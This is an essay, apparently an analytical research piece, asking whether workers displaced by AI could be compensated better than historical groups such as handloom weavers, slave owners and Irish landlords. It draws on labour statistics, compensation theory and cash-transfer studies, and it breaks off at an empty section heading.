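# Could people displaced by AI be compensated more easily than earlier displaced groups?

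## The claim that AI displacement could be cushioned

People who lose paid work to AI systems lose their wages and, with them, some of their influence over employers and governments. Economists have argued about earlier versions of this loss since the 1810s, when English textile workers known as the Luddites protested against spinning frames and power looms. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that new machines would bring both prosperity and widespread "technological unemployment". The optimists have mostly been right. As Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), real wages and the number of jobs have risen fairly steadily across the industrialised world since the middle of the nineteenth century. The usual explanation is that cheaper production lowers prices, which raises demand, and meeting that demand takes more workers.

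AI could break that pattern if it does the new jobs as well as the old ones. Some writers think that even then the people it displaces could fare better than earlier displaced groups, because the economy would be richer and people today have votes, legal rights and savings.

Suppose an insurer replaces a 48-year-old claims assessor with an AI system, and no other insurer is hiring. She might rely on government payments, perhaps unemployment benefit at first and a permanent income later. She can vote for a party that promises such an income. She may have a legal right, such as to severance pay or to a pension she has already earned. She may also own a small share in the capital that replaced her, if her pension fund holds stock in the insurer or in the company that built the system. The payments, legal rights and shares all depend on the state, because a legislature must keep funding the payments,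 courts must enforce the rights, and laws must protect small shareholders.

Her case is an example of *displacement*, a group's loss of income and influence because other people or machines now do the work it used to be paid for. She would still be displaced if she found a new job at half her old salary. A *cushion* is any payment, service, right or asset that limits the harm.

*Leverage* is a group's ability to withhold something from others, or to harm them, if they refuse to pay it. Claims assessors who go on strike can stop an insurer from settling claims, but once a machine settles the claims, their strike costs the insurer nothing.

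The *labour share* is the part of national income paid for work; the rest goes to owners of capital and land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around 60% in the United States, where it has barely changed for over a century. Full automation would end pay for work, which is how most income now reaches people.

The last difficulty is the *commitment problem*, which arises when people don't believe a promise because the party making it will later be able to gain by breaking it. Suppose the insurer offers the assessors an income for life if they help to install the system. Once the system is running, the insurer no longer needs their help and can save money by paying them less than it promised. The assessors can foresee this, so the offer is worth little to them when the insurer makes it.

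### Aristocrats, horses and the case for hope

Optimists argue that growth would make support cheap, that displaced people have votes, welfare states and legal rights, and that people would still own the capital.

The growth claim is that when a machine replaces the assessor, claims still get settled, and at lower cost. Total output is at least as large as before, so the winners could in principle make up her loss and still be better off. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of company spending, found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced a dollar of labour with about three cents of AI. The other ninety-seven cents go to profits or lower prices, and a government can tax part of them. However, the study cautions that substitution inside some firms is compatible with rising demand for labour in the economy as a whole. Savings on one budget line also don't establish how fast the national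 economy will grow.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, made a historical version of the growth claim when he replied to Kulveit's (2025) post of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the industrial revolution cost aristocrats much of their influence as a class but did not necessarily make them worse off individually, because the world is not zero-sum, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise lose power relative to AI systems and still live well by trading with them. Barnett's argument went beyond compensation, because he thinks AI systems may have interests that count morally, so a peaceful loss of human power might even be good. His narrower point, that a group may lose rank without living less comfortably, does not depend on that view.

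David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, uses the same aristocrats to make the opposite point. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that they owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed the new wealth. Both accounts can be true, because an aristocrat could live as well as his grandfather had while his share of the national income shrank. But aristocrats had income from rents, whereas a displaced claims assessor loses their wage. The aristocracy is therefore decent evidence that people with assets can lose power comfortably, but rather weak evidence about people who have only their work to sell.

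They find the horse a more worrying precedent. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee supply the figures. The American population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. Then engines came into use on city streets and farms, and by 1960 only about three million animals remained. Anyone in 1900 who expected demand for horses to last because it had survived earlier technologies would have been badly wrong. People who expect wages to keep rising because they have risen for two centuries could be wrong too.

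Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that this could happen to human labour in the long run. In 2015 they doubted that it would happen within a decade, and they expected people to keep wanting human teachers, waiters and coaches. Their reply to Leontief, however, is mostly that people have more than their labour, since unlike horses they can vote, own capital and revolt. Turchin makes a similar point about leverage in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, where he notes that horses are physically powerful but have no social power, and that their owners decided whether they lived.

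The political claim rests mainly on the vote. Voters already override markets on minimum wages and many other matters, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect them to use the same power to resist becoming economically irrelevant. Their model is Alaska, which puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays most residents a yearly dividend from it. Alaskans approved the constitutional amendment behind the fund by two to one. The dividend was $1,884 in 2014, which helps but is far less than a year's wages. A LessWrong essay, *Is Progress Inevitable?*, argues that once a political system has included a group, it is very hard to exclude that group again. It cites countries such as Norway and Botswana, which draw much of their wealth from natural resources and have kept inclusive institutions, though it offers this partly as a hope.

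Apart from what governments hold, all the wealth in capitalist societies belongs to people, directly or through vehicles such as retirement funds. Brynjolfsson and McAfee infer that people can choose to redistribute that capital when machines take their wages. Barnett likewise points to retirees, who live without working. Tom Davidson extends this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income becomes capital income, and capital belongs to humans. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may push those wages down to subsistence, and if it doesn't, governments can tax them at more than 50%.

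Davidson also says that only a small fraction of humans would own the assets. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede this, citing Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5% of total wealth. Even if humans will own the capital, it takes a separate argument to show that the claims assessor will own some of it.

### The sceptical reply

Kulveit and colleagues think the hopeful claims rely on conditions that displacement would remove. On their account, economies and states have served people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. Without it, firms would no longer need workers, and a state that lives off taxes on AI profits would have little incentive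 to represent its citizens. Deliberate steering would also weaken, since people would have less to bargain with. Under Kulveit's post, Ian Turner asked Barnett what humans would have to offer in trade. The paper allows for a milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous through capital, redistribution or a basic income but have less and less say over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

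The two camps agree that people could live comfortably without work, but disagree about whether anything would make that last. Davidson's main disagreement with the paper, however, is about whether *all* humans would lose power. He thinks it far more likely that a few owners, executives and officials would keep it. He may well be right, and that would matter a great deal for humanity as a whole, but it would do very little for the assessor, who is not one of those few.

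### Where displacement stands in late 2026

Full displacement is a hypothesis about the future. Official figures put American unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026). Hiring was weak, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). But layoffs were rare. New claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since May 1969, although one economist distrusts figures from Thanksgiving week (ETV Bharat, *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969*, 2026). AI is also creating construction and factory jobs. Both sectors shrank in 2025, but from January to October 2026 factories added 101,000 jobs and construction added 95,000, a turnaround The Straits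 Times attributed partly to data centres (*US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

Ben Casselman of the New York Times wrote in *AI Was Supposed to Come for Our Jobs* (2026) that economists roughly agree that AI has had no striking effect on overall employment, though its effects may be starting to appear in some areas. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes's *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

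Researchers studying AI displacement have focused most on entry-level work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The paper presents these findings as descriptive, not causal. Some of the divergence predates generative AI. The estimated effect also falls by about half after controlling for education, as *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) notes.

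Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same trouble in household survey data and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates rose in the summer of 2026 about as it does every summer. It did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Both results could be right, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer may find other work.

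Interviews at 58 American firms by economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, are consistent with AI reducing hiring more than it causes layoffs. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian report on the study, says that only two firms had eliminated a role and laid someone off because of automation, while two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut contractors. All the firms were Anthropic's customers, so they are not a representative sample of the economy.

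Goldman Sachs estimates that AI caused 208,000 American job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million workers laid off from 2023 to 2025, whether or not AI was involved. It also describes another Goldman study, which found that people laid off from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find work and were some 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. The delay was longer for those aged 35 and over. The official survey behind the study has no question on whether AI caused a job loss, so Goldman had to infer this from the occupation, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the post.

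If the early harm does fall mostly on people who are not hired, compensation that depends on losing a job will not reach them. Severance pay does not help a graduate who never got the job, and neither does most unemployment insurance.

### Four tests

Whether the assessor would be better placed than people displaced in earlier times depends on four things. Support has to be *affordable*, meaning that a government can raise enough from an AI economy to provide a decent income for everyone in her position. It has to be *obtainable by vote*, because the people seeking it may no longer have any leverage at work. It has to be *kept over time*, even after those who pay for it no longer need anything from those who receive it. And some of it should be *owned*, so that part of her income comes from assets in her own name and does not depend on each year's budget.

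A strong result on one test can sometimes make up for a weak result on another. For example, a displaced person who owns enough assets can live with an unreliable legislature. Affordability can't make up for other weaknesses in this way, because it only means that support is possible, and a government that could easily pay her but has no reason to would still leave her with nothing.

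## Set the benchmark from groups displaced before the welfare state

Whether the assessor would do better than earlier displaced groups depends partly on how well those groups did. The fairest comparison is with people who, unlike her, had no welfare state. Three British cases fit this description. Handloom weavers lost their living to the power loom. Slave owners lost the people they had held as property when Parliament abolished slavery in 1833. Irish landlords sold their estates to their tenants under a land act of 1903.

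To compare the groups, it helps to ask the same five things about each:

- How large was the loss, as a share of what the group used to earn?
- How much of the loss did anyone make good?
- What could the payer afford? For a government, the natural measure is the cost as a share of national income or of tax revenue.
- What leverage did the group have? In this period that includes seats in Parliament as well as strikes and riots.
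- What legal form did its claim take? Courts enforce a title to land, but they don't enforce a customary wage.

The first three have rough numerical answers. The other two need judgement, and people could reasonably score them differently.

### The handloom weavers

From the 1780s, spinning mills made so much cheap yarn that manufacturers competed for people to weave it, which raised weavers' wages. Allen (2016) writes in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that weavers in this golden age earned two or three times a labourer's wage, and that one British man in ten wove cotton. The weavers' high wages also gave manufacturers a reason to replace them. The first commercially successful power loom worked at only about half the speed of a good handweaver, and Allen calculates that it would not have been worth installing if weavers had earned no more than labourers.

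*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts a weaver's average weekly earnings at 240 old pence, or £1, in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Prices rose a little over the same period, so by the early 1820s real earnings were about a quarter of their peak. Yet the number of weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and stayed near that level into the early 1830s. Some may have stayed because they disliked factory discipline, but mostly they had no other work to go to. The mills employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820.

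The weavers had little leverage. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and for most of the period the law forbade workers to bargain together. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, many of them angry about weavers' wages, the authorities broke up the meeting by force. By the 1830s workers could legally combine, but this didn't help weavers much because anyone could learn their trade quickly and machines were taking it over.

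They did get inquiries. Committees of the House of Commons considered and rejected a minimum wage for cotton workers in 1808 and 1811, but a select committee that sat in 1834 and 1835 recommended regulating weavers' wages. John Maxwell, the MP for Lanarkshire, asked the Commons for leave to introduce a bill along those lines. The House refused by 129 votes to 41, according to Hansard's record of the debate, *Hand-loom Weavers*.

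Nobody in the debate seriously denied the distress. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, argued that fixing wages would remove none of the causes the committee had listed and that the principle would have to extend to every other trade. John Bowring, an MP who had sat on the committee, asked what a starving weaver would do if the legal wage were ten shillings and the only work on offer paid nine. He also described Lyons, where masters and weavers broke an agreement on wage rates within a week and the dispute ended in bloodshed. These are decent arguments, and a legal minimum for handweaving would probably have pushed manufacturers towards the power loom even faster.

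But they are arguments against fixing wages, and a government can compensate people without fixing anyone's wage. William Gillon, another MP, saw this and challenged Thomson to propose £20 million for the weavers, reminding the House that it had recently voted that sum to the slave owners and £1 million to the clergy of Ireland. None of the later speakers whose words Hansard records took up the challenge. So Parliament refused to regulate wages and showed little interest in paying the weavers, but it never voted on compensating them. Most of the weavers' petitions had asked for better wages or lower taxes instead.

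In July 1837 the Commons voted for a royal commission on the weavers, after its proposer warned that continued distress might lead to disturbances (Hansard). Thomson had opposed even an inquiry, and he told the House that December that it would only raise the weavers' hopes and that he did not believe any law could relieve them (Hansard). The economist Nassau Senior completed the commission's report in 1841, according to History of Information. The commissioners thought the best help would be to move weavers into other work, according to William Cunningham's economic history *The Industrial Revolution*. Cunningham himself thought the government was right to stay out because the trade was already doomed, which is a good reason not to prop up handweaving but a weaker one for not helping the weavers.

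The only regular payment the weavers could get came from the Poor Law, under which each parish taxed local property to keep its poor alive. In Oldham nobody topped up weavers' earnings this way in 1824, but by 1833, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, the parish was raising family earnings to 2 shillings, or 1 shilling and sixpence, a head (a shilling was 12 pence). Visitors to 876 Manchester weaving families in 1837 found them living on about 2 shillings a head each week, which left about one and a half pence a day for food and clothing after rent, fuel, soap and candles.

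The parishes that paid were often poor themselves. A parliamentary committee reported in 1827 that local funds were nearly exhausted in many places and that some of the poorer ratepayers now needed help themselves; *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* (2017) reprints the passage. The national government did not make up the shortfall. When weavers in one Yorkshire district were in severe distress in 1842, the Home Secretary told the Commons that he had sent no public money to support the poor rates, only a share of a charitable collection (Hansard).

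### The slave owners

In August 1833, Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery. It freed more than 800,000 people and gave their owners £20 million, about £25 for each person freed. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), a Bank of England working paper, describes the money as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The owners and their allies could have made abolition slower or harder, and the £20 million bought their consent. The enslaved received nothing, although they had by far the strongest claim on any ordinary view of justice.

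The sum was equal to 40% of the Treasury's annual income and about 5% of British GDP, according to the campaign group Tax Justice Network (2020). The government borrowed it. The historian Nicholas Draper explains in Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* that a syndicate led by the bankers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore underwrote £15 million of new government securities, and the government handed over the other £5 million directly as stock. That stock paid 3.5% and went to owners in Barbados, Mauritius, the Cape of Good Hope and the Virgin Islands, according to Bennett and Anson in *The Compensation Agency Business*.

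Most of the owners sold their stock for cash instead of holding it for the interest. Anson and Bennett traced £3.4 million of the stock and found that by 1844 almost none of it still belonged to the people who had received or collected it. Owners who had sold no longer depended on later Parliaments to honour the debt, which British taxpayers went on servicing until 2015.

### What it would have cost to pay the weavers

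Gillon's challenge raises the question of whether Britain could have afforded to compensate the weavers as it did the slave owners. If £20 million was 5% of GDP and 40% of Treasury income, GDP was about £400 million and Treasury income about £50 million.

In 1830 the average weaver earned 165 pence a week less than in 1806. There were about 240,000 weavers and 240 pence in a pound, so making up the whole difference would have cost:

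240,000 weavers × 165 pence × 52 weeks ÷ 240 = about £8.6 million a year

That is about 2.1% of GDP, or around 2.5% after allowing for a 10% rise in prices. It is also 17% of Treasury income, and it would have been due every year. Paying it for twenty years from a fund earning 3.5% interest would have required about £122 million at the start, six times what the slave owners got. The estimate covers only cotton. One MP said in 1835 that 800,000 people lived by weaving of all kinds, though his figure may well include weavers' families. If every one of them had lost as much as a cotton weaver, the annual cost would have been about 7% of GDP.

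So a minister could honestly have said that full compensation was too expensive. But 240 pence was a boom wage, and the government could have aimed lower. Raising the weavers from 75 pence a week to the 124 pence that cotton factory workers earned in 1820 would have cost about £2.5 million a year, or 0.6% of GDP, so £20 million would have paid for nearly eight years. The government would have had to close the list of claimants to avoid drawing more people into weaving, which was difficult because the trade had no register of members. Owners of slaves and land were much easier to identify.

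The parishes were short of money, but the Treasury had raised eight times this annual sum for the slave owners. Thomson also did not cite cost in 1835. Lack of money may explain why nobody offered the weavers their old incomes back, but not why the national government offered them so little.

### The Irish landlords

By 1903, governments had spent decades trying to settle the conflict between Irish landlords and their tenants. According to Irish Farmers Journal's *The Irish land question*, George Wyndham, the Chief Secretary for Ireland, hoped that turning tenants into owners would also weaken the demand for Home Rule (Irish self-government). His 1903 act did not force landlords to sell, so the terms had to be attractive.

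Landlords received an average of 22 times the annual rent, according to the encyclopedia entry *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*. Those who sold their entire tenanted estates also got a 12% bonus from the government. Earlier acts had paid landlords in government stock, but the 1903 act paid cash. The tenants borrowed the price from the state and repaid it over about 68 and a half years, according to *The sale of the Leinster estate* (2013). The family of the Duke of Leinster, Ireland's highest-ranking peer, was among the first to sell.

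The landlord of a farm let at £100 a year got £2,200 for it and a taxpayer-funded bonus of £264, so he could keep his old income if he earned about 4% on the money, with no rents to collect. The tenant, repaying £2,200 over that period at 2¾% interest, would pay about £72 a year, well below the old rent. Both sides could gain because the state borrowed cheaply and spread the repayments over two generations.

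*Irish Land Bill*, a newspaper report from March 1903, describes a plan for £100 million in Treasury loans and a £12 million gift to encourage land sales. Tenants were to repay the loans, so the gift was the main planned cost to the public. The *Irish Land Act, 1903* (Irish Statute Book) capped the bonus fund at £12 million and financed it with guaranteed 2¾% stock, on which Parliament paid the interest.

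Even these terms did not last. The stock lost value, money ran short and the Treasury revised the bonus. In a 1909 debate, an MP moved to restore the full 12%. Hansard (1909) notes that the old rate still applied to every agreement signed before 24 November 1908. The bonus for landlords who had waited depended on the next bill.

### Does payment follow property?

| | Handloom weavers | Slave owners | Irish landlords |
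|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | Very large: about three-quarters of real earnings | Large: control over the labour of more than 800,000 people | Small in income, larger in local standing |
| Payment received | Very little: parish relief at around 2 shillings a head | Large: £20 million in cash and stock | Roughly full: 22 years' rent plus 12% |
| What the payer could afford | Factory-level wages for 0.6% of GDP a year; full compensation for about 2% | 5% of GDP, once, with borrowed money | £100 million of credit, repayable by tenants, and a £12 million gift |
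| Leverage | Weak: few votes and easy to replace | Strong: could obstruct abolition | Strong: could refuse to sell; peers sat in the House of Lords |
| Legal form of the claim | None: a customary wage | Property, as the law then stood | Title to land |

These cases suggest that money went to people with property and influence in Parliament, and that neither need nor the payer's wealth mattered much. This may be right, but three cases can't establish it, especially when they were picked because they differ so sharply. The slave owners and landlords had both property and influence, and the weavers had neither, so the table can't show which of the two mattered.

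A rival explanation is that governments often pay for what they take but rarely for what people lose to cheaper competitors. Parliament ended slavery and the state designed the Irish sales, whereas the weavers lost their trade to competition. A wealthy manufacturer ruined by the power loom would presumably have got nothing either. If this is the real rule, the assessor's prospects of compensation look poor whatever her political influence, because AI displacement will mostly come through the market.

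One small episode counts against the rival explanation. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who patented an early power loom, spent about £30,000 on the machine and never profited from it. Allen recounts that Parliament gave him £10,000 in 1809 because other people had infringed his patents. The state had taken nothing from Cartwright. His loss was commercial, much as the weavers' would be, but the law treated what he lost as property. The weavers had received their first refusal only a year earlier. Still, this was one award to one man, and a legal claim did not always protect its holders. Japan's government, for example, cut the stipends it had promised the samurai.

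Relief under the Poor Law is the better counterexample. It went to people with no property and no vote because they were destitute, and it could arrive fairly quickly. When the supply of American cotton failed in 1861 and 1862, most unemployed mill workers had to turn to it within four to eight weeks of losing their jobs, according to Boyer (1997). But relief gave them only enough to survive on, while people compensated for property received something close to their old income.

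The Spitalfields Acts, which fixed wages for silk weavers in east London, fit the pattern even less well. These weavers had no more property than the cotton weavers did, but they lived close enough to Westminster to march there, which may have helped them. By Bowring's account, however, weaving a silk bandana cost at least 4 shillings and 8 pence in Spitalfields and no more than 3 shillings and 6 pence in Manchester, so the trade began to leave, and Parliament repealed the acts. Bowring was arguing against wage boards and had every reason to choose this example, but any employer would have found the price gap he describes hard to ignore.

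Bowring's case is also a small piece of evidence about electoral pressure, since his constituents had enough influence to embarrass him but not to win his support. Many of them were weavers who had petitioned for the bill, and out of deference to them he promised not to vote on it. He then "paired" with a supporter of the bill, which meant that neither man voted and their votes cancelled out.

The assessor has both kinds of claim. Her salary is like the weavers' customary wage, and her earned pension is closer to the landlord's signed agreement. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that whether workers share in the gains from a new machine depends largely on their political voice and bargaining power. The assessor at least has the vote, which most weavers lacked.

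## Decide what counts as adequate compensation

A politician who promises to compensate the claims assessor could mean keeping her alive, as parish relief did for a weaver's family, or letting her keep her whole income, as the 1903 act did for an Irish landlord, or something more ambitious. The table sets out four standards. It assumes that she earned $60,000 a year, that necessities cost $20,000, and that income per head triples over the next twenty years (growth of about 5.6% a year). All figures are adjusted for inflation.

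| Standard | What she should get | At first | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence floor | Enough for food, housing, heating and medical care | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Former income | Her old salary | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Constant share | The same fraction of income per head as she used to earn | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Full replacement | An income, plus the standing, daily structure and bargaining power that work gave her | At least $60,000 | No obvious sum |

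Whether an income floor is adequate depends on prices. Since 2010 Iran has paid everyone a fixed monthly sum to make up for the fuel subsidies it abolished. The payment started above subsistence level, but inflation very quickly eroded it, according to the review *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*. Linking the payment to a general price index would help, but not if housing and energy became more expensive while most other things became cheaper.

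Compensation based on former income suits someone with a mortgage and a long work record. But it preserves the old pay gaps, so a displaced surgeon would get several times as much as a displaced cleaner, even though neither now works. It also gives nothing to a graduate who was never hired.

The aristocrat who lived as well as his grandfather kept his former income, but his share of national income shrank. It's debatable whether he lost anything that deserves compensation. Wages have mostly risen with the economy, so a displaced worker who only ever gets her old salary misses the raises she could have expected. But her pay might have stagnated anyway, and she does nothing to produce the later growth. If everyone were displaced, preserving workers' share would mean giving them the roughly 60% of national income that now goes to wages.

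Current proposals mix these standards. In a debate that Semafor ran in April 2026, Elon Musk used the phrase "universal high income", which sounds like former income or better. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, calls his proposed AI Dividend an insurance policy, which suggests making up for a loss. But he also argues that AI companies built their wealth on everybody's data and work, which is an argument for giving everybody a share of that wealth. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute argues against such ideas by estimating the cost of paying $1,000 a month. That payment comes to $12,000 a year, which is below even the floor in the table.

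### Gains that could compensate and gains that do

Optimists who say that AI's winners could compensate its losers are using the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay anything. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it actually leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

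Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he thought an economist needed to show only that the rest of the country could compensate the landowners and still gain. Whether it should was, in his view, a political question. Hicks didn't insist on payment either, but he wanted economists to be more explicit about which tax changes or other policies would deliver it.

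To apply the test to the assessor, suppose the insurer replaces her at the rate *Payrolls to Prompts* found, about three cents of AI for each dollar of labour. The AI costs $1,800 a year and the insurer saves $58,200. If it gave her the entire saving, she would be $1,800 short of her old salary but would have her days free. If she values that free time at more than $1,800, there is enough money to leave everyone better off, and growth elsewhere in the economy would add to it. If she would rather be working, the insurer's saving is too small to compensate her fully. Whether the saving is enough therefore depends partly on what the job was worth to her apart from the pay.

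The test also has a logical flaw. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test, and reversing that change can then pass too. This can happen when a change produces more of one good and less of another, as AI might if it brought cheaper services and less rewarding work.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, stress that workers may not end up better off even when they could be. In an economy whose markets work well, any innovation that raises output can benefit everyone if redistribution costs nothing. But if taxing the winners destroys too much output, it may be impossible to compensate the losers, who would then have rational grounds to oppose the innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz think full compensation is probably feasible. They compare compensation to insurance that people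 could have bought before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, and that would have paid out when wages fell. Because nobody could buy such insurance, redistribution after the innovation serves as a substitute.

This argument supports a minimum close to the worker's former income, since anything less leaves the worker worse off than before. It doesn't settle how to divide any remaining gains. Korinek and Stiglitz point to experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another can veto the split. People often veto splits they find unfair, even though they lose money by doing so, but the assessor can't veto the machine.

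### Does money make up for lost work?

Studies of mass layoffs give an idea of how much harm compensation would have to make up for. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records for 1980 to 2006. It looked at long-serving men who left firms during large job cuts, which makes it less likely that they lost their jobs because they were already ill. In the year after displacement, their death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected. The gap then narrowed, but twenty years later their annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. An earlier version of the paper estimated that a worker displaced at 40 would lose about a year and a half of life if the effect persisted. Other research, summarised by the economist Ann Huff Stevens, links displacement to divorce and to worse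 schooling and job prospects for the workers' children.

Lost earnings seem to explain part of the rise in mortality after layoffs. Sullivan and von Wachter found that male workers who lost more earnings tended to suffer larger rises in mortality. But those who lost the most probably also spent longer out of work or took worse jobs, so we can't tell from layoffs alone how they would have fared if someone had kept paying their old wages.

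An experiment in Bangladesh came closer to separating the effects of money from those of work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. One group did paid survey work for two months, walking round their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Another group got the same money without the job, and a control group got only a small fee for answering weekly questions.

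The job raised an index of well-being, which combined depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures, by 0.21. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically different from zero. The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, close to the 0.26 gap at the start of the study between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. Hussam and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the workers were willing to give up a cash payment to keep working for free for a while. The work seems to have helped mainly by making people feel more valuable to their families. The researchers found little sign that having company or a sense of serving the community mattered.

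The nonprofit OpenResearch ran a much longer test of cash in the United States. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The larger payment was worth about 40% of the average household's income. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but by the second they were no happier than the control group. In the same trial, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large but brief improvements in stress and food security, no gain in physical health, and no gain in mental health after the first year. Miller's page *New Research* also reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

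Bourne and other critics mostly cite a different result from this trial. Recipients worked one or two fewer hours a week, and the share of them in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points. But *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper, counts 30 randomised American trials with published employment results, and on average the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. This dispute matters a good deal for policy today, but it would matter very little if there were no jobs for the payments to discourage people from taking.

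The most hopeful evidence comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. The United States forced most Cherokee off their land in the 1830s, and the Eastern Band descends largely from people who managed to stay. In 1996 it opened a casino and began paying every member a share of the profits, on average at least $5,000 a year. By chance, researchers had begun following local children in 1993. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,266 of these children, including 320 American Indians, when they were 25 to 30 years old.

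Those whose families had received the money reported about a third as many anxiety symptoms and half as many depression symptoms as the others, after adjustment for differences that existed before the casino opened. They were also in better physical health and better off financially. Their social relationships and alcohol problems were no better.

However, everyone who got the money was American Indian and almost nobody in the comparison group was, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the payments from that of other changes for the tribe, such as the community investment funded by half the casino's proceeds. Copeland and colleagues reply that the benefits were larger for children whose families had received the money for longer, and for those with two American Indian parents, whose families received two payments. That is decent evidence that the cash itself helped, although having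 two parents at home may also have helped. An earlier analysis, described in an *Annual Research Review* article on cash programmes, found that children's psychiatric symptoms fell in families that the casino lifted out of poverty but stayed high in families that remained poor. This suggests that a payment too small to end poverty might do little for mental health.

The Cherokee and OpenResearch results are less contradictory than they look. The Cherokee payments had no end date and reached children early, whereas the OpenResearch recipients were adults who knew the money would stop after three years. The Cherokee also received profits from a business their tribe owned, rather than a gift from a charity.

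### When nearly everyone is out of work

People who lose their jobs might feel less ashamed if none of their neighbours had jobs either, and some of the harm that Sullivan and von Wachter measured might then disappear. A Pennsylvanian who lost his job in 1980 could see his neighbours leave for work each morning. Retirees, whom Barnett cites, are rarely ashamed of not working.

But unemployment has hurt people even where it was normal. In the 1930s it devastated the Austrian town of Marienthal, where a woman who had lost her factory job told researchers that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". In the refugee camp only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month, yet having a job still helped. That makes the camp the closest of these cases to mass displacement, but conditions there were very different from those in a rich country. Hussam and colleagues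 warn against extrapolating from people who had fled ethnic cleansing and were doing light, part-time work. A job may also have meant more there because so few people had one, and that extra benefit would disappear if a government gave everybody a job.

Displaced people could also lose bargaining power as displacement spreads. Most of the OpenResearch participants had jobs when they enrolled, and a third lived with a partner who might also earn. An extra $1,000 a month makes it easier for someone in that position to turn down a bad job or hold out for a better one, but it gives no bargaining power to someone who will never get an offer. Even the Cherokee, after losing so much, still had a casino that outsiders would pay to visit. If AI systems can do nearly everything more cheaply, far fewer people will have anything to offer in exchange, and those who live on payments will depend on whoever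 makes them.

### What a cash payment can replace

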